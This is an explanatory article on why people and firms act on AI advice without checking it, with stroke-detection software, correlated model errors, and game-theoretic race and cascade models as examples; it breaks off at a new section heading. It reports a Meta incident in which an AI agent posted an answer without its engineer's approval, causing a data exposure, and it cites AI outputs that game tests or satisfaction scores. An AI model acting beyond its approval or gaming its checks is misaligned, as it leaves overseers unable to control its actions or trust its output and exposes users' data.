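# Adoption of unverified AI advice under market and competitive pressure

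## What it means to act on unverified AI advice

People ask AI systems for diagnoses, forecasts, legal drafts and computer code, and they often act on the answers before anyone has checked them. Checking takes time, and delay matters more when a rival is close behind, a deadline is near or a patient is getting worse. Whether acting without checking is justified depends on how often the advice is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it.

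Suppose a patient arrives at a small hospital at night with the signs of a stroke and has a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. Software analyses the scan and reports a clot in one of the brain's large arteries. Only a bigger hospital can remove the clot. The doctor on duty can order the ambulance now or wait until an expert radiologist has looked at the scan. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*, a comparison of two such programs, describes the need for a fast and accurate reading of these scans and the lack of an immediately available expert radiologist at some hospitals.

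Waiting does harm because brain cells die quickly while the artery stays blocked, but the software makes mistakes. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, which pools 11 studies, found that such programs detect 87% of blocked large arteries and correctly clear 95% of patients without one. About 30% of ischaemic strokes (the kind caused by a blocked vessel) involve a large artery, according to *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*. At these rates, the software would raise about 30 alerts for every 100 ischaemic stroke patients, three or four of them false, and would miss about four blockages. False alerts may be more common in routine use. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports them in up to 20–30% of cases.

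The doctor may also have a middle course, which is to have staff start preparing for treatment or transfer while the confirming scan runs. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* proposes this for an even earlier alert, from the plain CT scan that precedes the angiogram. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions* cites a randomised trial in which AI detection was associated with shorter treatment delays, and suggests that part of the benefit comes from notifying the team sooner. The middle course works because preparation is easy to undo, and it is less available for a share purchase or a court filing.

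### The terms

AI advice means any output of an AI system that a person or firm can act on: a recommendation, forecast, diagnosis, draft, proof or piece of code. Verification means finding out whether the advice is right, independently of the system that gave it, before acting on it. The verification cost is the money, labour and expertise that the check uses, and the cost of delay is what the user loses by waiting for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that everyone who wants to verify a text has to reconstruct its argument, so many people repeat the same work. This seems to hold well beyond science.

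Unverified adoption means acting on AI advice without checking it, or after a check too weak to catch the likely errors. The term describes what a person does, regardless of their state of mind, so it differs from "cognitive surrender". *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* uses that phrase for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. A person can think hard about whether to check the advice, decide not to, and still adopt it unverified.

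Users can also discard the advice. *PA-User* (2026) simulates users who encounter AI-generated content and accept, verify or discard it. Their choice depends on their trust, the stakes and the effort they have left. When the stakes are set to zero in every field, the simulated user always accepts. Verification in this model identifies where an item came from with 92% accuracy, but it does not establish whether the item is true.

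### Four things that pass for a check

Rereading the output is the check that takes the least effort. It can catch contradictions, sums that do not add up and anything the reader already knows to be false, but not an invented reference that looks real. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* states that "plausibility is what generation produces", so readers cannot judge whether a text is reliable by how plausible it sounds. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. The value of rereading therefore depends on what the reader already knows. An engineer who redoes the calculation from her own knowledge is verifying the output rather than rereading it.

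One easy way to check AI advice is to ask the same system again. This exposes answers that vary between attempts, but it does little to catch mistakes the system makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collected three more answers to each question from each of two models. All three repeated the original mistake in four of nine audited errors for one model and two of eight for the other. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the argument in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) that self-checking cannot detect errors a model makes consistently.

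Others ask a different system, which is better, but by less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on questions of Colombian law, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%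 of the questions.

Agreement between AI systems is evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues. Some experiments do suggest that a second AI helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote them and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a small preprint by a single author, and even the mixed pair missed more than two in five errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also argues that consensus across models can work well, but it examines six problems where the panel agreed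 on an answer marked wrong. Two were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models had all absorbed the same convention or heuristic from chemistry or physics, so a vote could not have exposed the error.

The stroke doctor, too, needs to know whether a second program misses the same patients as the first. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison on 50 patients in which two commercial programs missed 22% and 26% of blocked arteries. Those percentages don't show how many patients both programs missed.

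An independent source is one whose errors do not share an origin with those in the advice, such as a court register for a legal citation, a laboratory measurement for a prediction, or a radiologist for a scan. Checking against one can reveal invented facts and misconceptions common to many AI systems, provided the source covers the point at issue and does not repeat AI output. Consulting such sources also accounts for most of the expense of verification. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists obstacles in poorer settings, including unreliable connections, scarce local reference works, paywalls and the price of mobile data. It measures how thoroughly people verify by the number of sources they report consulting. That number is a fair measure of effort but a doubtful measure of independence, since several websites may have copied the same source.

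Waiting for the outcome can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. People who have already acted on the advice can learn from the outcome, but it comes too late to count as verification. Those who hold back can verify the advice by watching how others fare with it, though the others bear the harm if it is wrong. Outcomes can also be slow to appear and hard to interpret. A stroke patient may do badly after a correct alert or well after a false one. Even across many patients, the effect of these tools on hard clinical endpoints remains uncertain, according to *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, because most studies report process times such as how soon treatment began.

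### Three pressures to act first

An early-adopter reward is the extra gain from acting on good advice before others do. For example, an investor with a correct forecast profits by buying before the price moves. An investor who spends a day checking the forecast first may miss the profit but loses no money.

Rivalry creates harsher pressure because the slower party loses something it already had or needs to survive, such as a customer, a contract, or its place in the market. It also gives people a reason for preemption, which means acting earlier than they otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. If every firm in a market took a week to check the advice, none would fall behind, but each has a reason to take less time. Because the loss depends on what others do, a shared rule or agreement could in principle remove this pressure.

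An agreement among competitors would not help with an urgent problem, because delay does harm even without competition. The stroke is one such case, and computer security is another. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may have only hours to repair a software flaw after its disclosure, instead of the days or weeks they once had. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises applying a patch immediately when attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, and more generally updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. A patch is not AI advice, but the same reasoning applies. A public authority can sensibly recommend speed over checking and still exempt systems where a bad change could injure someone.

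The pressures often occur together. A security company racing to protect its clients, for example, faces both an emergency and a rival. If such companies agreed to slow down, the emergency would remain.

### Automation bias, overreliance and underreliance

Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information, can occur without a deadline or a competitor. Shaw, who worked on *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, told the business-school publication Knowledge at Wharton that people who chose to consult ChatGPT adopted its answer over 80% of the time even when the researchers had made it wrong.

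In practice, bias and pressure are hard to tell apart because both can lead someone to act on unverified advice. In March 2026, for example, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer without the engineer's approval, and an employee acted on it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that engineers then had unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. Meta confirmed the incident to Mann in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that Meta's spokesperson said the employee knew the reply came from a bot and that "other checks" would have prevented the problem. None of these accounts mentions a deadline. The employee may have trusted the agent too much, or may have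 been busy with other work.

Pressure can also lead people to act on unverified advice by strengthening the bias. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more time and attention than they have, and that wanting to save time can lead people to rely on a system regardless of trust. Asking people afterwards why they didn't check the advice helps only a little in separating pressure from bias, since it is easier to admit to having had no time than to not having thought of checking. The cleanest way to separate them is to keep the advice fixed and change the deadline or the reward. Any uncritical acceptance that remains when people have ample time and nothing to gain by hurrying cannot come from the pressure.

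Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own judgment is worse. Both terms describe behaviour, and both depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Unverified adoption means following advice without checking it, whether or not it is right. A person can therefore adopt correct advice unverified without overrelying on it, or overrely on wrong advice after checking it against a poor source. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system may perform well without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

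Counting these errors is harder than defining them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it as overreliance when a person starts with the right answer but switches after receiving wrong advice, and notes that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first answer already matched the advice. Experimenters can ask for that first answer, but offices and hospitals seldom have a record of it. Ibrahim and colleagues used a looser definition to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, counting cases where people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. But an incident database includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often people failed to check AI advice and no harm resulted.

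Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm even when it is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues link underreliance to distrust after past errors, systems whose workings users cannot follow, and people's overestimates of their own ability. Doctors may also stop responding promptly to stroke alerts after receiving many false ones, a pattern that *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* calls alert fatigue.

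### When skipping the check is right

Checking AI advice is worthwhile only when the harm from the errors it would catch outweighs the effort and delay. Much everyday advice isn't worth checking by this standard, and neither is some high-stakes advice when delay is dangerous enough. If a false alert means a needless ambulance ride and an hour's wait means lasting brain damage, a doctor who sends the patient at once may be deciding well, even if the software turns out to be wrong.

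A decision to act on unverified AI advice is a guess unless the person making it knows how often, and where, the system fails. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, tested how much that knowledge helps. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for checking only part of its output. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share of output that needed review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 test configurations. Adding a step in which the tool checked its own output reduced the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the tolerance.

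The discussion so far concerns what is right for the person who decides. Acting on unverified advice may benefit that person but harm clients, patients or members of the public who had no part in the decision, which is an externality. When many users consult the same or similar systems, they can also all make the same mistake at once. No single user has much reason to guard against these correlated errors.

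Whether competition causes people to skip checks is a separate question. Economic models and arguments about very capable advisers can show that competition would have this effect under stated assumptions. Controlled experiments can show that it does, at least for the people and stakes in the laboratory. Field data can establish cause only where something outside the users' control changed the pressure on them. Surveys, case reports and AI companies' own accounts record what people did and the reasons they gave, but not what the same people would have done with more time.

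## Economic models of the race to act first

Whether a check pays is at first a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the advice is wrong, d the share of errors that a check catches, and L the loss from acting on wrong advice. Someone who acts without checking expects to lose p·L to errors. Someone who checks loses only through the errors that slip past, which comes to p·(1 − d)·L, so the check saves p·d·L. It uses up the verification cost c and brings the cost of delay D. Checking therefore pays when

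p·d·L > c + D.

Being late with bad advice loses nothing, because hurrying would have gained nothing. D is therefore the loss from being late with good advice, multiplied by the chance that the advice is good. The value of d depends on the kind of check and can be close to zero for mere rereading. The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a check rejects good advice and the user loses its value.

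People therefore have less reason to check as AI systems improve. Suppose d = 90%, L = 400 and c = 5, with no time pressure. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 18 on average, well above its cost of 5. If the error rate falls to 1%, the check saves only 3.6, and a sensible user stops checking. The average loss from errors is then 4, compared with 2 when the advice was worse but the user checked it. The user is still better off, because the total including the cost of checking falls from 7 to 4, but anyone else harmed by the errors is worse off.

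### Two firms with the same advice

A rival raises D, which changes the calculation. In an illustration with invented figures, two firms receive the same advice from the same system. The advice is wrong 5% of the time, and acting on wrong advice costs 400. A check costs 5 and catches 90% of errors. Correct advice is worth 100 to the firm that acts on it first, 40 to the firm that acts second, and 70 to each if they act at the same time. A firm that skips the check acts before one that makes it. A firm that catches an error does not act and loses only the cost of the check.

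If both firms check, each has a 95% chance of earning 70, or 66.5 on average. Each pays 5 for the check and loses 2 to missed errors, which leaves 59.5. If neither checks, each again expects 66.5 but loses 20 to errors, which leaves 46.5. If only one checks, the firm that skips the check expects 95 minus 20, or 75, and the firm that checks expects 38 minus 7, or 31.

| Expected payoff to a firm | Its rival checks | Its rival skips the check |
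|---|---|---|
| It checks | 59.5 | 31 |
| It skips the check | 75 | 46.5 |

Each firm does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. It gets 75 instead of 59.5 if the other firm checks, and 46.5 instead of 31 if the other skips. So both skip and get 46.5 each, although both would get 59.5 if they checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula gives the same result. When the advice is correct, a firm loses 30 by dropping from first place to a tie or from a tie to second place, so D is 28.5. Checking saves 18, which is less than the total loss of 33.5 from checking. If both firms check, neither falls behind, so neither loses the 28.5.

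Making the check cheaper does not solve the problem. Even if it were free, a firm would do better by skipping it, whatever its rival did. Against a rival that checked, the firm would get 75 by skipping and 64.5 by checking. Against a rival that skipped, it would get 46.5 by skipping and 36 by checking. Making the check faster would work, because an instant check would cost only 5 and save 18. Checking also becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once a wrong decision costs the firm itself more than about 744. Both firms would also check if the reward for speed were smaller, with first place paying 83 and second place 57. With the original prizes, the advice would have to be wrong about 9% of the time for checking to be the better choice.

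The dilemma thus depends on the reward for speed being large compared with the firm's own loss from an error. The frequency of such rewards has to be established empirically, and it surely differs between, say, share trading and bookkeeping.

### Preemption

In the illustration a firm checks fully or not at all. Real firms can check for an hour or for a week, and this can make the race harsher. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled how firms choose when to adopt a new technology. A firm on its own would wait until adoption was cheap enough. With a rival, whoever adopts first earns more until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other does better by adopting in May, which gives the first a reason to choose April. The firms stop moving their dates earlier only when adopting first would be so premature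 that it is worth no more than adopting second. The race has then eliminated the first mover's extra gain, which economists call a rent. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that in a market of two firms the threat of preemption makes the rents equal.

The same can happen when firms are free to cut a check short. Suppose the loss in the illustration rises to 1,500, twice the level at which both firms would make an all-or-nothing check, and the errors caught and money spent grow in proportion to the time a firm gives to the check. Two firms that both finish and act together get 54 each. A firm that finishes and still manages to act first gets 82.5, and one that finishes and comes second gets 25.5. Neither firm can count on the 54, because stopping slightly early wins first place at almost no extra risk. Each firm therefore tries to stop earlier than the other, until one acts after about 9% of the full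 check. Going first is then worth 25.5, the same as the other firm gets by finishing its check and coming second. Both firms get less than half of the 54 they could have had, and the one that acts first makes only a token check despite the heavier penalty for error.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found limits to this. Rents need not be equal when there are more than two firms. And if the gain from preemption is small enough, two firms can both adopt late, which is the best outcome they can share. If acting a day sooner wins few customers, a firm has little reason to cut its check short or to fear that its rival will.

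Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, modelled markets in which early entrants create benefits for those who follow. Each firm then waits, hoping the other will go first, and entry comes too late rather than too soon. This may apply to much of the adoption of AI advice, since firms that wait can see how others fare with it. The usual prediction of premature entry also depends on firms having the same entry costs, according to *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*. Firms that use AI advice differ widely in how quickly and cheaply they can check it, so a race between firms with equal costs is best treated as a limiting case.

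### The value of waiting

An investment that a firm cannot undo is often worth delaying even when it looks profitable today. A firm that waits can go ahead if the news is good and drop the idea if the news is bad. Economists call this flexibility a real option. The more uncertain the future, the more the option is worth, because the firm can still profit from the best outcomes and avoid the worst.

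*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applied this reasoning to companies considering an AI system. A company can deploy the system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deploying has a large, unrecoverable cost. The company earns money at once and learns something, but the installed system captures only part of any later progress in AI. Waiting costs nothing, and the company decides after seeing that progress. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing directly, but it gives the company knowledge it can use later, such as how to prepare its data and judge the system's output.

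A company has good reason to deploy a system that is already very useful, that will teach it a lot in use, or whose parts are easy to replace as better models appear. Waiting makes sense when the future is uncertain and a pilot would teach little that lasts. A pilot is better than waiting when it raises the expected value of the later decision by more than it costs. A polished demonstration fails this test if it leaves the company with nothing it can use later.

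In Tewari's illustrative figures, the values of piloting, waiting and deploying immediately depend on how much the company expects AI to improve and how much of that improvement an installed system would capture. If capability is 1 now and expected to reach 1.8, and the system would capture 20% of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system would capture 80%, deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. If expected capability is instead 2.4 and the system would capture only 20% of the improvement, the pilot's value rises to 0.726, while deployment is worth 0.016. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full commitment, contrary to the usual advice to hurry.

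The model represents competition only as a penalty subtracted from the value of piloting or waiting. In the case where a pilot is worth 0.117 and deployment −0.098, the company would switch to deployment if the penalty exceeded about 0.215. It would then deploy at an expected loss because holding back would lose even more. The model does not determine how large the penalty is or how it depends on what rivals do, which Tewari leaves to later work. He discloses that he works for a firm that invests in AI and may hold investments the subject affects.

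Tewari writes about whole systems rather than single pieces of advice, but a user who receives advice every day faces a similar decision about whether to rely on its source. A company can pilot the system on old cases with known answers to learn roughly how often it errs, and then decide which later advice to check. Tewari's model assumes that what the company will learn from a pilot is fixed in advance. He notes that a real pilot may also show whether the intended use works at all, which gives a company another reason to run one. A company that must make a single decision on a short deadline can seldom use a pilot unless it ran one beforehand.

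### Care against speed

Tewari's model represents the rival only as a number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal article 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and accounts for how many teams there are and what they know about each other.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins and the system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the system works. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

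The solution is short when no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The two are equal when

s = μ/(e·n),

and the teams take full care if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and it is 80%. More rivals mean less care because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. Care rises with μ, since cutting corners gains little in a contest that skill mostly decides.

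More information about capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. Suppose there are two teams, with enmity e = 1 and importance of skill μ = 2. If nobody knows any team's capability, both take full care and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own, the model gives a 33% chance of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking less care. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its care to stay ahead. However, full information can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

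Much of the model carries over to people who use AI advice. Firms bidding for the same contract with AI-drafted proposals also trade care against speed, and they have more reason to cut checks when there are many bidders, when second place is worth little, and when a quick bid matters more than a good one. A less obvious prediction is that a firm may cut short a check it would otherwise have finished if it learns that a rival is almost ready. The model's treatment of failure carries over less well, because a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, whereas a firm that acts on bad advice usually hurts itself and its clients but not its rivals.

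### When failure ruins everyone

In a 2002 model by Weeds, two competitors racing for a single prize both hold back when there is enough uncertainty. Tan (2026) cites this model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and argues that the restraint disappears when a failure would ruin the loser of the race as well as the winner.

Two developers are competing to deploy a very powerful AI system worth V. It works safely with probability π. If it fails, each developer suffers a loss R, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the developer that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

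- Leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·R − I
- Follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·R

The term (1 − π)·R appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)·π), a threshold that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

In an invented example, the system is worth 40 and works safely 80% of the time. Deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 200, and the follower gets no share of the system's value. The leader expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower −40. Both expect to lose, but the leader loses less, so each would rather lead. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles to 400, the leader expects −58 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 22. Tan calls the range of values in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because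 a careful developer would demand a more valuable system before taking the risk, while the racing developer's threshold does not change.

A developer's confidence in the safety of its own system can make the race worse. Suppose a developer in this example believes its own system would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 10% of 200, or 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to deploy. By this reasoning, it should deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from going first.

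The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that somebody will deploy. The follower's payoff applies only in that case, so Tan compares leading with being overtaken and leaves out the case in which both developers hold back. Tan defends this by treating the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the first mover's advantage. If holding back could persuade the rival to do the same, a developer would compare −18 for deploying with roughly zero for mutual restraint, and would not deploy.

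In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends, at the latest, when a further advance would raise a firm's profits at a lower percentage rate than the rate at which it risks losing them all. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. A greater danger makes this latest stopping point come sooner. In one of their examples, doubling the initial risk cuts the time to reach it from about 3.5 units to 1.7.

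This may not hold when a firm takes a long time to find out that its rival has stopped, because the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone, and it is the only equilibrium if the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality. The risk of a shared catastrophe can stop a race if the competitors can see each other stop, so Tan's result is best read as a warning about races in which no competitor expects its rivals to return its restraint.

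This also qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, which does harm when a team learns how close its rivals are but can do good when a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Users of AI advice are at a disadvantage in both respects, because firms can often see a rival's product launch, price change or court filing, but not whether anyone checked the advice behind it. A firm that takes a week to verify advice cannot easily prove this to a competitor, so the competitor has little reason to do the same.

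For most users, though, Tan's cancellation does not occur. A trading firm that buys on a bad forecast loses money, while a rival that waited does not. Because the loss appears only in the leader's payoff, a larger loss encourages caution, as in the illustration of the two firms. Tan reaches the same conclusion for developers when a penalty falls on the deployer alone. Ruin is closer to shared when one firm's mistake also harms its competitors, as when automated selling sets off a market crash. The importance of the prize applies more widely. In Tan's formula, the pressure to deploy first disappears as the follower's share approaches one half, and users of advice seldom compete for a prize as lopsided as control of a very powerful AI.

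### Copying in place of checking

Unlike a leader, a firm that arrives later can look at what others have done. If several competitors have adopted a system's advice, that looks like evidence that the advice is good, and copying them costs much less than checking it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how such copying can lead a whole population to the same mistake even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

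Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right more often than not, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. The first person follows her clue. The second makes the same choice if his clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both adopt, the third person knows that the first had a favourable clue and that the second probably did. This outweighs an unfavourable clue of her own, so she adopts whatever her clue is. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue, which leaves the fourth person in the same position she was in. He also adopts, as does everyone after him, in what is called an informational cascade.

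Cascades start quickly and often go wrong. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formulas give a nearly 80% chance that the third person is already copying. In the long run, about 25% of cascades settle on the wrong choice. Someone who followed only her own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of a thousand people is hardly more reliable than one person acting alone. If people could see each other's clues instead of choices, they would eventually get it right. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a cascade as a complete blockage of learning.

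If the private clue is the result of checking AI advice, a person in a cascade has no use for it, because she would act the same way whatever the result. The clues in the 1992 model are free. If getting one took money or time, as checking does, nobody in a cascade would get one. Cascades are also fragile. Because they depend on the clues of the first few people, a little new public evidence can reverse them. A company that publishes the results of its check therefore helps those who decide later more than one that only announces that it has adopted the advice.

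AI advice weakens two of the assumptions that make it reasonable to copy other firms. The first is that firms have independent clues, but firms that consulted the same system effectively share one. The second is that early adopters acted on what they knew. In a race, they may have acted early because they skipped checking the advice, in which case a follower can infer from their choice only what the system advised. A follower that received the same advice already knows this, so several hasty adopters can look like separate endorsements without adding any evidence.

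People may also copy others to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who worry about how the labour market judges their ability. Under certain conditions, these managers imitate each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is rational for the manager but wastes information useful to everyone. Scharfstein and Stein argued that this herding happens only if able managers tend to receive similar information, so that a manager who departs from the others looks less able. In a published comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition is unnecessary except in special cases, which suggests that reputational herding could be more common than the original argument implied.

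A manager loses less from a wrong decision when her competitors make it too, which lowers L in the condition for checking. Suppose the damage to her reputation is 400 if she is wrong alone but only 100 if her competitors are wrong too. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 90% of errors, checking reduces her expected loss by 18 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. If a check costs 5, she would check in the first case but not in the second, even with no deadline and no prize for speed. Publishing the results of other firms' checks could break an informational cascade, but it might not change this manager's decision, because she may already suspect that the advice is wrong. She would need some reward for being right when everyone else was wrong.

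## Economic models of markets where few users verify

Even a firm without competitors may leave AI advice unchecked, because a proper check can cost more than the errors it would catch. Three papers from 2026 model what happens when many firms or users decide this at the same time. None fits its model to data on how often people check, so each shows only what would follow if its assumptions held.

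### Cheap answers and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. Tasks run from easy to hard on a scale i from 0 to 1, and the cost to automate one is

c_A = i/K,

where K stands for computing power and the knowledge an AI system can draw on. The cost to verify the output is

c_H = w·t/S,

where w is the wage, S is the checker's stock of experience, and t is the time until the truth about the output comes out. That time can be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. K grows whenever companies add computing power or data, while S grows only as fast as people learn. Producing an answer therefore gets cheaper much faster than checking it.

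A firm automates a task when c_A is below w, the wage of a person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to verify the output when c_H is below B, the most it will spend on a check. These two thresholds create four zones:

- Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people can afford to check it.
- Runaway risk zone: AI is cheaper than a person, but a check costs more than the budget.
- Human artisan zone: people still do the work, and checking it is affordable.
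- Pure tacit zone: neither automation nor checking is affordable.

An example with invented figures shows how the zones shift. The wage and the budget are both 1, and t is spread evenly from 0 to 4, regardless of how hard a task is to automate.

| Share of tasks | K = 0.5, S = 2 | K = 0.8, S = 2 | K = 0.8, S = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Runaway risk | 25% | 40% | 50% |
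| Human artisan | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Pure tacit | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |

More computing power enlarges both automated zones. When people then lose experience, tasks move from the safe zone into the risky one, even though the AI system has not changed.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline because people gain it through routine work, which AI takes over first. In their model, if junior staff get half as much practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of a check doubles. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding fits the argument but does not measure anyone's ability to check AI output. Experts who check it also produce corrections that developers can use as training data, so their work speeds up the automation of their own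 field.

Even well-paid experts have limited time. An expert who can review 50 outputs a day can check everything when the firm produces 50 a day, but only 5% when it produces 1,000. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to sample outputs and prioritise which to review.

### When skipping the check pays

In this model, a firm deploys AI work without expert review when

c_A < w and c_H ≥ B.

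The firm chooses the budget B, so the condition depends on what errors cost the firm. It sets B to minimise its spending on checks plus its own losses from unchecked work, so it spends until the last unit of money prevents only one unit of loss. If the firm pays nothing for the harm it causes, B falls to the lowest feasible level. B rises with the amount of AI work the firm deploys and falls as the systems become more reliable at doing what their users want.

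The condition is incomplete as a guide to one firm's decision. It compares the AI system's cost with a wage but leaves out what the firm itself expects to lose from unchecked errors, although the formula that Catalini and colleagues give for the firm's profit does subtract this loss. With the notation of the previous section, and assuming that a person would make no errors, unverified adoption is the firm's best choice when

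p·d·L < c + D and p·L < w − c_A.

The left-hand condition means that a check would cost more than it saves. The right-hand condition means that unchecked advice is better than paying a person, even after counting the expected cost of mistakes. L includes only the losses the firm bears, so both conditions are easier to meet when clients or the public bear the rest.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks like a success when it arrives. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. Another is an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. They measure the harm as

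X = (1 − τ)·(1 − v)·N,

where N is the amount of AI work in use, v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is the degree to which the systems do what people want. If N is 100, v is 50% and τ is 0.9, X is 5. If the amount of AI work doubles and the verifiable share falls to 37.5%, X rises to 12.5.

Two assumptions make the model more pessimistic than it needs to be. First, it counts only verified AI work as production, although a correct answer is just as useful unchecked. The model therefore overstates the harm of skipping checks when the advice is mostly good. Second, the formula for c_H treats checking as difficult whenever the outcome is slow to appear, but many checks don't require waiting for the outcome. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes even if the case lasts a year. The formula uses experience as a proxy for such shortcuts, but a novice can use a court register too.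 The runaway risk zone is probably smaller than the formula implies wherever an independent source is easy to consult.

### How individual habits add up

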